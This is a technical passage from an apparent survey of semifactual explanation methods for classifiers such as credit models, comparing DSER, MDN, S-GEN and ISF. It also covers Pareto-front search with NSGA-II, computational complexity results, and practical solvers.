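The sparsity scores also suggest that DSER was not finding the lowest loss. Under Aryal and Keane's 2026 settings, which add no penalty for a second change, the lowest loss would usually have a sparsity score of 0.5 or less, but DSER scored at least 0.85 in 2024. This argument holds only if the 2024 settings were similar. Aryal and Keane chose those settings by grid search, which tries combinations of values, but the 2024 paper does not list the results.

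### Could it be the use of a reject method on ordinary decisions?

Artelt and Hammer designed the loss for inputs that the model rejects, but Aryal and Keane's data sets consist of ordinary decisions. The loss printed in the 2024 comparison still has the original certainty terms, including the reject threshold θ. It does not require x' to have the same class as x. Aryal and Keane calculated certainty with a nearest-neighbour model and used a separate random forest mostly to check that explanations had kept their class.

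When the model accepts an input, the two certainty terms oppose each other. Suppose r(x) is 0.8, θ is 0.4 and both weights are 1.

| Certainty of the candidate, r(x') | Feasibility penalty | Certainty-floor penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 (same as the input) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The feasibility term penalises the input itself, because the model is certain enough to accept it. As certainty falls from 0.8 to 0.4, that penalty shrinks and the certainty floor's penalty grows by the same amount. The total stays at 0.4, so the loss does not discourage candidates with much lower certainty.

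This mismatch can produce invalid explanations, but with equal weights it doesn't account for short ones. The certainty terms never add more than 0.4 to the penalty that the unchanged input has, and with C_sim = 1, moving 0.4 standard deviations offsets that. Much larger certainty weights could keep the search near the input, but only if certainty changes nearby. With an equal vote among five neighbours, the number used in 2026, certainty has only three possible values, so many small changes don't affect it.

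The mismatch could still have shortened the average distances indirectly. If DSER's more distant candidates often changed class, and Aryal and Keane excluded those that failed the random-forest check, the averages would mainly include closer candidates. Aryal and Keane do not report how many of DSER's explanations failed the check.

### Could it be the solver?

A solver that stops too early fits the published scores well. A simplex search that collapses near its starting point returns a very small change to one feature, which would give low distance, high sparsity and high robustness. Early stopping could also explain the perfect diversity in 2022, because the diversity term penalises a feature once the first search has used it, and the next search can then collapse onto a different one.

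DiCE's results also suggest that the search method matters. The DiCE loss that Aryal and Keane give *penalises* distance from the input, but DiCE's distance scores on the two data sets in the table were 13 and 18 times as high as DSER's. Some of that gap may come from another term in the loss, which rewards differences among the explanations for the same case. Some may also come from the random search, which can reach distant points without taking a series of small steps.

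The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because neither Artelt and Hammer nor Aryal and Keane report the solver's starting point or step size. Aryal and Keane's 2026 comparison includes DSER, but it doesn't settle the matter because it pools the eight methods and reports only the best explanation for each case.

One could distinguish a solver failure from a problem with the loss by extending the change in each DSER explanation slightly further in the same direction and recalculating the loss. If the loss falls and the decision stays the same, the solver stopped too early. If the loss rises, the weights or the certainty terms are keeping the change small. Repeating the check on inputs that the model rejects would show how much of the problem comes from using the method on ordinary decisions.

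## Can the trade-off be handled without one weighted sum?

Someone would still have to set the weights even if the solver always found the lowest loss. In DSER's loss, the balance between sparsity and distance depends on the ratio of C_simple to C_sim, which is the number of standard deviations one more changed feature must add to be worth including. Few people at a bank would know whether it should be 0.5 or 2. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) describes the same difficulty for counterfactuals and notes that goals measured on different scales need especially careful weighting.

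### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose the furthest valid explanation has a distance of 3 if it changes one feature, 3.5 if it changes two and 5.2 if it changes three. With μ = 1 and C_sim = 1, the three losses are −3, C_simple − 3.5 and 2 · C_simple − 5.2. The two-feature explanation has a lower loss than the one-feature explanation only if C_simple is below 0.5, and a lower loss than the three-feature explanation only if C_simple is above 1.7, so no value of C_simple selects it. As C_simple rises past 1.1, the best explanation jumps from three changes to one.

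On a graph of distance against number of changes, a straight line from the one-change explanation to the three-change explanation passes through a distance of 4.1 at two changes. The two-change explanation lies below that line, so optimising a weighted sum will never select it, whatever the weights.

A bank that wants the strongest explanation using at most two features should get the one at 3.5, even though the second change adds only half a standard deviation.

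The earlier loan example had no such gap. Its best distances were 3, 4.24 and 5.20, so each extra feature added less distance than the last. Even there, the explanation that changed two features had the lowest loss only when C_simple was between about 0.95 and 1.24, so trying weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would have missed it.

### Finding the front with a cap

The alternative is to find the good compromises first and then choose among them. One explanation *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of the valid explanations that no other valid explanation dominates. All three explanations above are on it, but a two-change explanation at a distance of 2.9 is not, because the one-change explanation is sparser and further away.

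This front is short, because the number of changed features is a whole number. With 20 features, it offers at most 21 combinations of sparsity and distance, including the unchanged input. To find them, one can cap the number of changes at k and maximise the distance:

maximise ‖x' − x‖₂ subject to ‖x' − x‖₀ ≤ k and h(x') = h(x)

Each feature also needs a limited range, so that a maximum exists. Caps of 1, 2 and 3 then give distances of 3, 3.5 and 5.2.

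*Multiobjective Optimization*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, strongly favours caps over weighted sums for two reasons. A cap is easier to choose than a weight because it has the same units as the goal it limits, here a number of features. Caps can also be used to find solutions on parts of the front that no weight would give. For counterfactuals, Artelt and colleagues likewise give the constrained problem as the classic definition and the weighted loss as an alternative.

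DSER's loss already contains most of what a cap on the number of changes requires. Raising μ from 1 to 2 removes the penalty on the second change. The two-change explanation then has a loss of −3.5, the lowest of the three whenever C_simple exceeds 1.7. If distance is bounded, a large enough C_simple makes μ a hard cap and needs no further tuning.

Another option is to rank the goals. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* describes a method, called hierarchical or lexicographic, that optimises the most important goal first, then the next, while allowing the first to get slightly worse. If distance comes first, its best value is 5.2. A user willing to give up a third of that still needs a distance of at least 3.47, and the sparsest explanation that qualifies is the one with a distance of 3.5.

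### Most Distant Neighbour: scoring stored cases

Aryal and Keane proposed Most Distant Neighbour (MDN) in 2023 as a simple baseline for other methods to beat. It considers only stored cases with the same decision as the input. For each feature in turn, it separates the cases with higher values from those with lower values, and scores every case in each group:

score = (number of matching features) / F + (difference on the key feature) / (largest such difference in the group)

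Here F is the total number of features. MDN returns the case with the highest score for any feature.

Both parts of the score run from 0 to 1, which removes the problem of units. But the formula is still a weighted sum, with both weights fixed at 1, and each changed feature lowers the score by 1/F, which is only 0.05 with 20 features. A case that matches the input on 19 of the 20 features and covers 30% of the available range on the key feature scores 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25. A case that matches on only five features but covers the whole range also scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Covering the other 70% of the range therefore offsets 14 more changed features.

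In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane compared MDN with the Local-Region method and three versions of KLEOR, using each of about 107,000 cases in seven data sets as an input. MDN ranked first on three of six measures. Its explanations were the furthest from the input on four data sets. Another measure counts the stored cases that are closer to the input than the explanation is, and MDN had the highest count on three data sets. The third measure was MDN's own score, which it maximises by design. MDN ranked fourth of the five methods for closeness to the typical cases of its class, probably because it tends to pick outliers.

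Its main weakness, as noted earlier, was sparsity: on three data sets, none of its explanations changed only one or two features. Aryal and Keane suggested giving more weight to matching features, and in 2024 they divided the score by the number of features that differ:

new score = old score / (F − number of matching features)

In the example above, the case with one changed feature keeps its score of 1.25, while the case with 15 falls to 0.08.

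Under this revision, a case with one change always scores more than (F − 1)/F, and a case with two changes can score at most (F − 1)/F, so any one-change case beats every two-change case, however little it changes the key feature. Among cases with two or more changes, there is still a trade-off. With 20 features, a two-change case that covers 30% of the range scores 0.60, and a three-change case that covers all of it scores 0.62.

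However, a better formula cannot help MDN find a case that is not in the store. Even with the new formula, MDN's sparsity score on HELOC was 0.09 in the 2024 comparison, equivalent to about 11 changed features.

### S-GEN: gain instead of distance

Kenny and Huang designed S-GEN for people who have received good news. Someone whose loan the bank has approved may want to know whether a smaller down-payment would also have been enough. Distance alone is a poor guide because a large change can be unwelcome. S-GEN therefore maximises *gain*, which is how much the person would benefit. For an applicant who wants more time with their family, working fewer hours and still getting the loan is a positive gain, and working more hours is a negative one.

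A classifier contains no information about what people want, so someone has to define gain by hand, ideally for each person. In their experiments, Kenny and Huang set one direction per feature for everyone. In the German Credit data, for example, the loan's amount and duration could rise and the applicant's savings could fall. Some of these directions are hard to see as benefits. In COMPAS, a data set for predicting reoffending, having more prior offences counts as a gain.

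Gain should also include the side effects of a change. If someone earns less, for instance, their debt-to-income ratio rises too. S-GEN can include such effects through a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that each calculate one feature from the features that cause it and a background term for everything else. The usual way to work out the effect of a change has three steps:

1. Solve the equations for the background terms that fit this person.
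2. Set the changed feature to its new value.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on it.

S-GEN then measures gain between the original features and the recalculated ones. This complicates sparsity, because changing one thing may alter several features. For example, "even if you earned less" describes one change, but at least two of the classifier's inputs change.

For m explanations of the same case, the objective is to maximise

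(1/m) · Σ (plausibility × gain) + γ · diversity

where the sum runs over the m explanations and γ is the weight on diversity. Robustness is a constraint: every point in a small neighbourhood of each explanation must also receive the favourable decision. (The printed definition requires the lowest model output in that neighbourhood to exceed the cut-off ψ by more than ψ. With the suggested ψ of 0.5 and a highest output of 1, this is impossible. Elsewhere the paper requires only that the output not fall below ψ.)

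The objective has no sparsity term, but in the causal version, limits on which features may change partly replace it. S-GEN solves the problem separately for each permitted set of features, so a set with one feature gives an explanation in which the person acts on only that feature.

Without a causal model, S-GEN relies on weights again. It uses a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters a population of candidates and keeps the best. Two terms replace the robustness constraint, one for the share of nearby points that keep the decision and one for whether the explanation itself keeps it. Kenny and Huang chose the weights by grid search. On German Credit and Lending Club, the weights were 30 and 10 for the two robustness terms and 1 for diversity. On a breast cancer data set, all three were 10. A large gain can therefore outweigh a changed decision during the search,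 although the algorithm discards invalid candidates at the end.

Kenny and Huang tested this version against adapted forms of DiCE, PIECE and DSER, with one to ten explanations per case. Averaged over the three data sets, S-GEN had the best gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity. In tests on individual data sets, it was significantly better than both DiCE and PIECE in 11 of 16, and significantly worse than at least one of them in one, plausibility on German Credit. The comparison favours S-GEN because its objective includes all four measures, and sparsity was not measured.

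Kenny and Huang ran the causal tests on Adult Income and COMPAS, comparing S-GEN with two counterfactual methods that they stopped just before the decision changed. On Adult Income, including side effects raised S-GEN's average gain by about 15%, from 0.055 for the person's own action alone to 0.063. S-GEN also scored 0.84 for diversity, against 0.43 and 0.34 for the other methods. To test robustness, Kenny and Huang used an attack that searches for the smallest change that would flip the decision. That change was larger than 0.1 for 87% of S-GEN's explanations, against 54% and 7% for the other two methods.

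### ISF: one key feature and two separate goals

Informative Semi-Factuals (ISF), which Aryal and Keane published in 2026, is the key-feature method described earlier. It takes each feature in turn as the key feature. It then seeks a large change in that feature and a small sum of absolute changes in the others, without ever adding these two goals together.

Each candidate must also leave the decision unchanged and be plausible. ISF judges plausibility by estimating the density of real cases around the candidate. The logarithm of that density must lie within 1.5 standard deviations of its average over the data. (The printed constraint is reversed and would accept only candidates outside this range, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.) Because the range has an upper limit, ISF also excludes candidates in unusually dense regions.

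The earlier loan example shows the advantage of these two goals. In that example, each standard deviation of income or credit score adds 1 to the model's score, and the bank approves the loan if the score rises by more than 1. If income is the key feature and plausibility is ignored, raising income alone by 0.05 is not on the Pareto front, because raising it alone by 1 is better on the first goal and equal on the second. The front starts at (1, 0, 0), the furthest valid change to income alone. It then runs through (2, −1, 0) to (3, −2, 0), because each further unit of income requires a one-unit fall in credit score. A negligible change to one feature can do well on most of the measures used to test DSER, but it cannot be on this front.

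A weighted sum of the same two goals would single out only the ends of the front. With more weight on a unit of change in credit score than on a unit of income, the best point is (1, 0, 0). With less weight on credit score, the best point is (3, −2, 0). If the weights are equal, every point on the front ties.

ISF's second goal limits the size of the other changes but not their number. Minimising a sum of absolute changes pushes many of them towards zero, but a search based on random variation will rarely hit zero exactly, so a sensible count of changed features requires rounding or a tolerance.

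### How NSGA-II finds the front

ISF searches for the front with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. NSGA-II ranks candidates by dominance instead of the single score an ordinary genetic algorithm uses, so it needs no weights. It starts with a random population, and each generation goes as follows.

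1. Draw two candidates at random and keep the better one as a parent. Repeat this, then combine and randomly alter the parents until there are as many new candidates as old ones.
2. Pool the old and new candidates.
3. Give rank 1 to every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Set these aside, give rank 2 to those that nothing now dominates, and continue until every candidate has a rank.
4. Fill the next generation with all of rank 1, then all of rank 2, and so on, until a rank doesn't fit.
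5. Fill the remaining places with the candidates from that rank that have the most space around them.

The *crowding distance* measures this space. For each goal, it divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours of the same rank by the full range of that goal. It then adds up the results. Candidates at either end of a goal's range get an infinite value so that the search keeps them.

Suppose there are four places for eight candidates, with income as the key feature.

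| Candidate | Change in income | Total change elsewhere | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| E | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 | infinite |
| F | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | not needed |
| G | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2 | not needed |
| H | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3 | not needed |

Five candidates have rank 1, but the next generation has room for only four. B drops out because A and C are close to it on either side, leaving A, C, D and E.

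NSGA-II also handles constraints without weights. It ranks every candidate that meets the constraints above every candidate that breaks them, and ranks those that break them by total violation, smallest first. An input that the model would approve therefore can't outrank a valid candidate by being very far away, as it can under DSER's loss. The rule gives less guidance when constraints are either met or not met, as ISF's are, because a candidate just across the decision boundary then counts the same as one far beyond it.

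The search is not guaranteed to reach the true front. In one of Deb and colleagues' test problems, which had a very large number of inferior local fronts, NSGA-II got stuck on one of them. It found the true front after the researchers allowed larger random alterations.

### Choosing one answer from the front

ISF runs NSGA-II with a population of 50 for 100 generations, so each key feature can have dozens of candidate explanations. It chooses among them by examining how the reasons for the decision change between the input and each candidate.

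1. Place 10 intermediate points on a straight line from the input to the candidate.
2. At each point, calculate how much each feature contributes to the decision. ISF does this with SHAP, a standard method for dividing a model's output among its features, and leaves out the parts that come from interactions between features.
3. Summarise each feature's trend with *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of points along the line. It is the share of pairs in which the contribution rises minus the share in which it falls.

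Tau runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. If a feature's contributions at five points are 0.30, 0.28, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.12, nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so tau is −0.8. ISF requires a tau below −0.3 for the key feature and selects the candidate with the lowest tau. The feature with the highest tau becomes the hidden feature, which ISF adds to the explanation as the reason the decision held. ISF repeats this for every key feature and returns the best result.

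Tau measures how consistently a contribution falls, but not how far. A steady fall from 0.300 to 0.299 gives −1, a better result than the much larger fall in the example. The final choice therefore ignores distance and depends on the front having already excluded short changes. It could also favour a feature that hardly matters over one with a large but uneven effect.

The hidden feature also depends on the type of model. A typical bank scorecard adds separate points for each feature, so changing the loan amount does not change the points for credit score. Credit score can gain importance only if its own value changes or if the model combines features in more complicated ways, as the random forest in Aryal and Keane's tests can.

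### ISF against eight other methods

Aryal and Keane tested ISF on 38,223 inputs, covering every case in the Adult Income, Blood Alcohol, Diabetes, German Credit and HELOC datasets. They compared it with an ensemble of the eight methods from the 2024 comparison, which took the best of the eight methods' explanations for each input.

The first experiment measured how often the key feature's contribution fell while a hidden feature's rose. ISF's explanations showed this pattern almost 100% of the time on four of the five data sets, and more often than the ensemble's on all five. Since ISF selects for the pattern, this result mainly confirms that its search works.

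The pattern is also common in explanations from methods that do not search for it. In a sample of 10,300 of the best explanations from the eight older methods, 9,175 (89%) had it. Aryal and Keane take this as a sign that the pattern is a property of good semifactuals. Supporting that claim also requires knowing how often poor semifactuals have the pattern. With 20 features to choose from, at least one may well show a rising contribution by chance.

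The second experiment is stronger evidence, because it used measures that ISF does not select for directly. ISF scored better than the ensemble on sparsity and "trustworthiness" (how much closer an explanation is to its own class than to the other) on all five data sets, and on distance and plausibility on most of them. ISF therefore combined sparsity with distance, which DSER had not done. The ensemble was a demanding comparison because it could choose from eight explanations after seeing their scores. But it chose the best overall compromise, which may not be the best on any one measure.

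Aryal and Keane say a notable limitation is the amount of computation needed when there are many features. A population of 50 over 100 generations produces about 5,000 candidates for each key feature, or about 100,000 for a single HELOC case with 20 features. They suggest first narrowing the features to the most relevant ones.

### What someone still has to choose

| Method | Choices made in advance | How it selects one explanation |
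|---|---|---|
| DSER | a weight for each term, μ, θ | lowest loss |
| Capped search | maximum number of changes, range of each feature | greatest distance |
| MDN | how close two values must be to count as equal | highest score, with built-in weights |
| S-GEN | directions of gain, permitted changes, a causal model or weights | highest plausible gain, plus diversity |
| ISF | width of the plausibility range, minimum trend | steadiest fall in the key feature's contribution |

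Of these settings, the maximum number of changes is the easiest to explain to someone outside the field. S-GEN's directions of gain are also easy to understand, but they take more work because they differ from person to person. Few users could say what the minimum trend in ISF should be.

There is still a case for adjustable weights. *Multiobjective Optimization* points out that anyone who picks one solution from a front has indirectly chosen a single objective. ISF's selection rule expresses a preference as a weight does, but a user who cares more about distance has no simple way to adjust it. A bank that makes thousands of automatic decisions also can't have someone inspect a front for each one. Priorities differ between uses too. Kenny and Huang note that robustness may matter less if a person can act on an explanation immediately.

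Weights work well for preferences that can be traded off against each other, such as distance and diversity. They are much less suitable for the requirement that the decision stay the same, because an explanation in which the decision changes is not a semifactual.

Some counterfactual methods find the front first and apply weights afterwards. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R software package, includes a 2020 method by Susanne Dandl and colleagues that uses a modified NSGA-II to optimise validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. The method returns a set of explanations, and users can weight the goals after the search, so the weights don't arbitrarily affect the set itself. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) adds that reading the trade-offs from the front makes the explanations more diverse.

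*Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2024) turns this into a selection rule. It divides each candidate's value on each of four goals by the largest value for that goal, then adds up the scaled values using weights the user can adjust. A user who changes the weights can re-rank the list without running the search again.

Ranking a finished front this way still never puts the two-change explanation at 3.5 first, because the ranking is itself a weighted sum, but a user can now find that explanation on the list. Capping the number of changes at two will select it, because it is the furthest explanation left once those with more changes are removed.

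## How hard is it to find the best explanation, and what other solvers exist?

Capping the number of changes at two determines which explanation is best, but a solver still has to find it. This is hard partly because a model with 30 features has 2³⁰ − 1, or about 1.07 billion, sets of features that an explanation could change. Results for single features don't reliably predict results for larger sets, because changes can cancel each other out.

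The other difficulty is the reward for distance. Distance from x is a *convex* function; roughly, its graph is a bowl with x at the bottom. Minimising such a function is usually easy because every downhill path leads to the same place, but maximising it is harder because different uphill paths end at different points on the rim. Suppose a credit score can fall by 2 standard deviations or rise by 3 before it reaches the edge of the data. A search that reaches −2 will stop there, because every small step back reduces the distance, and will miss the better answer at +3.

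Each feature can move in two directions, so twenty features have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of directions. The direction for each feature can't be chosen separately, because the decision boundary makes how far one feature can move depend on the values of the others. If the range of the data were the only limit, one could choose the longer direction for each feature.

### P, NP and approximation

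Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with input size. A yes-or-no problem is in *P* if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, one can prove that some semifactual changes at least 10 features by presenting one that does and running the model on it.

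An *NP-complete* problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. *NP-hard* problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones but need not be in NP themselves.

An algorithm that cannot find the exact minimum quickly may still guarantee a result close to it. It has an *approximation factor* of c if its result is never more than c times the minimum.

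### The largest change to yes-or-no features

Alfano and colleagues, whose definition of a semifactual drops sparsity, asked how many yes-or-no features can change without changing the decision. The difficulty depends on the model:

- A *perceptron* adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The problem is in P.
- A *free binary decision diagram* asks about one feature at a time and never asks about the same feature twice on the way to a decision. Decision trees are a special case. The problem is again in P.
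- A *ReLU network* is a neural network whose hidden units output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. The problem is NP-complete.

Their example is a perceptron that screens job applicants. It starts from a score of 1, adds the weights of the features that are true, and recommends hiring if the total is at least 0. One applicant wants a full-time, on-site job for less than $5,000 a month, and scores 3.

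| Feature | Applicant | Weight | Fall in score if the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time job | no | −2 | 2 |
| Asks for less than $5,000 a month | yes | 2 | 2 |
| On-site job | yes | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Calculate how much each flip would lower the score, as in the last column.
2. Sort the features from the smallest fall to the largest: on-site, salary, part-time.
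3. Flip them in that order for as long as the decision stays the same. Flipping on-site leaves the score at 3, and flipping salary lowers it to 1. Flipping part-time as well would lower it to −1, so the algorithm stops at two.

The explanation is "even if you had wanted to work remotely for $5,000 a month or more, we would still have hired you." No semifactual can change more features. Every flip counts as one change, so choosing the flips that lower the score least allows the most flips before the decision changes. If the three flips that lower the score least change the decision, any other three would too.

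Flipping part-time instead of salary also gives a score of 1, so two explanations tie. Alfano and colleagues let the applicant rank the features to break such ties. An applicant who ranks part-time work first gets the part-time explanation, because the algorithm swaps the last flip for the preferred one and checks that the decision still holds.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues overstate what semifactuals show when they write, in a shorter account of the same work (*Theoretical Basis and Computational Complexity of Semifactual Explanations*), that semifactuals indicate which sets of features are not relevant to the classification. In their own example, the first explanation changes the salary, but salary matters to the model, which rejects anyone who wants part-time work at $5,000 or more.

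In a decision diagram, each path that ends in the same decision the applicant received gives a candidate explanation. The explanation can flip every feature except those where the path requires the applicant's actual answer, so the best path requires the fewest such answers. Suppose a tree hires anyone who asks for less than $5,000 and otherwise hires only full-time applicants. For an applicant who asks for less than $5,000, the first path to "hire" requires only the salary answer, which leaves the other two features free to flip. A large diagram can have a huge number of paths, but a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best one without listing them all.

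A small construction shows why ReLU networks are harder. Some pairs of features conflict, and each conflicting pair (a, b) has a hidden unit that outputs max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 if both features are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The decision changes if any unit outputs 1. For an input with every answer at "no", the largest semifactual switches to "yes" the largest set of features with no conflicting pair. Finding that set is the *independent set* problem, which is NP-complete and which Alfano and colleagues also use in their proof.

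### Adding the certainty floor

The perceptron algorithm works partly because the only constraint is that the score must not fall too far. DSER's certainty floor adds a second constraint, which can make the best explanation hard to find even for a linear model with continuous features.

Suppose a bank has refused a loan, and five features can each rise or fall by up to one standard deviation. A rise of one standard deviation adds 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points respectively. The bank approves the loan if the score rises by more than half a point, and the certainty floor requires that the score not fall. The distance can be at most √5, which requires moving all five features by the full amount. The points gained and lost must then cancel exactly, which is possible here because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4.

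The *partition* problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. It is NP-complete, so finding the furthest semifactual under both limits is NP-hard. A greedy rule that takes the numbers from largest to smallest and adds each to the group with the lower total fails on this list, giving totals of 17 and 13.

The furthest semifactual in this example is also a poor explanation because it relies on five changes cancelling out. A cap on the number of changes would exclude it and make the search much easier.

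### How the definition affects the difficulty

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney collected the known complexity results for counterfactuals and semifactuals. Since semifactuals have no agreed formal definition, results for one version don't carry over to another. Besides the largest change, researchers have studied the *minimum sufficient reason*, the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. In the hiring example, wanting full-time work is enough to be hired, so the applicant could be told "even if everything else in your application had been different, we would still have hired you."

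| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Largest change that keeps the decision | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | P | P | P |
| Free binary decision diagram | P | P | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and is probably larger. Minimum sufficient reasons are harder to find for ReLU networks because even checking a proposed set of features is hard. The check requires showing that no combination of values for the other features would change the decision.

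Combining models or adding requirements can also turn an easy problem into a hard one. Finding the nearest counterfactual is in P for one perceptron but NP-complete for an ensemble of them. It is also NP-complete for one perceptron if the counterfactual has to pass a plausibility check performed by a ReLU network.

The survey lists no results for DSER's version. It also lists none on the largest change for nearest-neighbour models or random forests, two of the three model types in Artelt and Hammer's tests.

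### Approximate answers can be hard too

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to approximate the weighted counterfactual loss within a factor of 2 to the power p(n), where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. If p(n) = n, for example, this factor is about 10³⁰ for a model of size 100. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models.

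The proof starts from *3-SAT*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a logical formula. An example of a clause is "not a, or b, or not c". Artelt, Olsen and Tierney build a model that outputs 0 if its input satisfies every clause and at least some large number M otherwise. They ask for a counterfactual with an output of 0, using squared error as the prediction loss and a λ of 1.

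For example, suppose the cost of a change never exceeds 20 and an algorithm guarantees a loss within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum. If the formula has a solution, the minimum loss is at most 20, so the algorithm must return an input with a loss of at most 20,000. Setting M to 142.5 gives every input that breaks a clause a loss above 20,300, so the algorithm must return an input that satisfies the formula, which solves 3-SAT.

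In this proof, the hard part is finding any input with the requested output, however far away. A bank rarely has this problem, because any past applicant whom the model approves is a valid counterfactual, if perhaps a distant one. A semifactual search never has it, because x already has the right decision. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney acknowledge that this difference makes their results hard to transfer to semifactuals, and call for similar studies of those.

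Their survey also cites a 2018 proof by Lily Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks can guarantee a counterfactual much closer than ln n times the minimum L1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 7.

The exponential theorem also applies only to discrete inputs, and the survey describes continuous features as largely unexplored. All these results concern the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if the inputs that arise in practice are easy.

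Fernandes and Rocha (2026) give an example of this gap in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, where they look for minimum sufficient reasons for linear models with a reject option. If the model accepts an input, the score only has to stay beyond one threshold, and a greedy method finds the smallest set of features. If the model rejects the input, the score has to stay between two thresholds, and they use integer programming. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but a standard solver took an average of only 1.5 to 167 milliseconds per rejected case across ten data sets with 4 to 784 features.

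The answers varied in length. On the breast cancer data, 2 of the 30 features were enough to guarantee rejection, so the other 28 could take any value. On a spam data set, the guarantee needed 44 of 57 features on average, which is too many for most people to read.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney suggest aiming for an explanation with reasonable properties rather than the best one. They add that some uses may need exact explanations, which would limit the types of model one could use.

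### Trying every small set of features

Sparsity makes the loss harder to minimise with solvers that move through continuous space, but it also makes exhaustive search practical. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 30 single features, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to try, so 4,525 queries are enough to find every semifactual that changes at most three features. This is consistent with the hardness results, which allow any number of changes. With a cap of three, the number of sets to try grows only with the cube of the number of features.

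Continuous features also require a search inside each set. The simplest is a grid, here with 50 values per feature.

| Features changed | Sets | Queries | Time at 100,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,500 | 0.015 seconds |
| 2 | 435 | 1,087,500 | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 4,060 | 507,500,000 | 85 minutes |

A full grid is therefore practical for one or two changes but slow for three. For triples, one could use a grid of 10 values per feature, which takes about 4 million queries, and then refine the best few results. One could also run downhill simplex inside each triple, starting in several directions.

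A solver can skip many sets of features without searching them. If the best pair so far gives a distance of 4, and the ranges of two other features allow a distance of at most 3.9, that second pair can't be the best. Starting with the pairs that have the longest ranges lets the solver skip more of the rest.

Unlike a single run of a solver, a grid also can't get stuck, and it tests every candidate on the real model, so the answer is always valid. It can still miss a slightly better point between two grid values. For single features, it also tests the smaller changes in between.

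Exhaustive search is impractical for inputs with many features. A small image of 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so a solver has to narrow down the sets first. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) narrows them down by searching a structured network of feature sets, then refines the result greedily. In a test on 60 cases, its counterfactuals changed 2.37 features on average. The average was 3.32 without the structured search, 5.05 without the refinement, and 7.40 without either. A semifactual method could borrow the structured search more easily than the refinement, because the refinement undoes changes, which brings the explanation closer to the original input.

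### Explaining a simpler model instead

Another way to avoid a hard search is to replace the model with a *surrogate* that is easy to explain. In their 2022 work on rejected inputs, Artelt, Visser and Hammer fitted a decision tree to nearby points and drew the explanations from it.

For semifactuals, a tree would make an exact search simple even with continuous features. Each leaf of the tree covers a box-shaped region, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Suppose a leaf has the right decision and the cap is k changes. The furthest point in its box takes three steps to find:

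1. Change every feature whose original value lies outside the box, moving it to whichever limit is further away. If this takes more than k changes, skip the leaf.
2. For each remaining feature, calculate how far it could move within the box.
3. Use up the remaining changes on the features that can move furthest.

Repeating this for each leaf and taking the best result gives the furthest sparse semifactual for the tree, provided every feature has a limited range.

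The result may not hold for the original model. Artelt, Visser and Hammer checked how often the tree correctly predicted that the model would reject the original case. It did so at least 80% of the time in nine of 12 combinations of data set and model, but only 50% of the time for a random forest on the Flip data and 31% for a nearest-neighbour model. In those two settings, many explanations came from a tree that was wrong about the case being explained.

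When Artelt and Hammer introduced DSER later that year, they similarly objected that a local approximation may not capture all of the model's behaviour. They also questioned whether linear models and decision trees are always interpretable. But *I do not know! but why?* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2023) extended the surrogate approach to semifactuals, and the code published with it still computes explanations from a local surrogate.

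The objection is stronger for semifactuals than for counterfactuals because the tree learns from points near x. A counterfactual is usually near x too, but a semifactual should be far away, where the tree may have had no training examples. Sampling more widely would help, but a small tree then has to describe a larger and more complicated region. Checking the answer on the original model takes only one query, and if the answer fails, one can try the next-best leaf.

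### Counting changed features in the loss

Another option is to keep the weighted loss and use a solver that handles jumps better. In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) do this with DANCE, a method first released in 2025. Its loss includes the share of features a counterfactual changes, along with terms for validity, proximity, diversity and plausibility.

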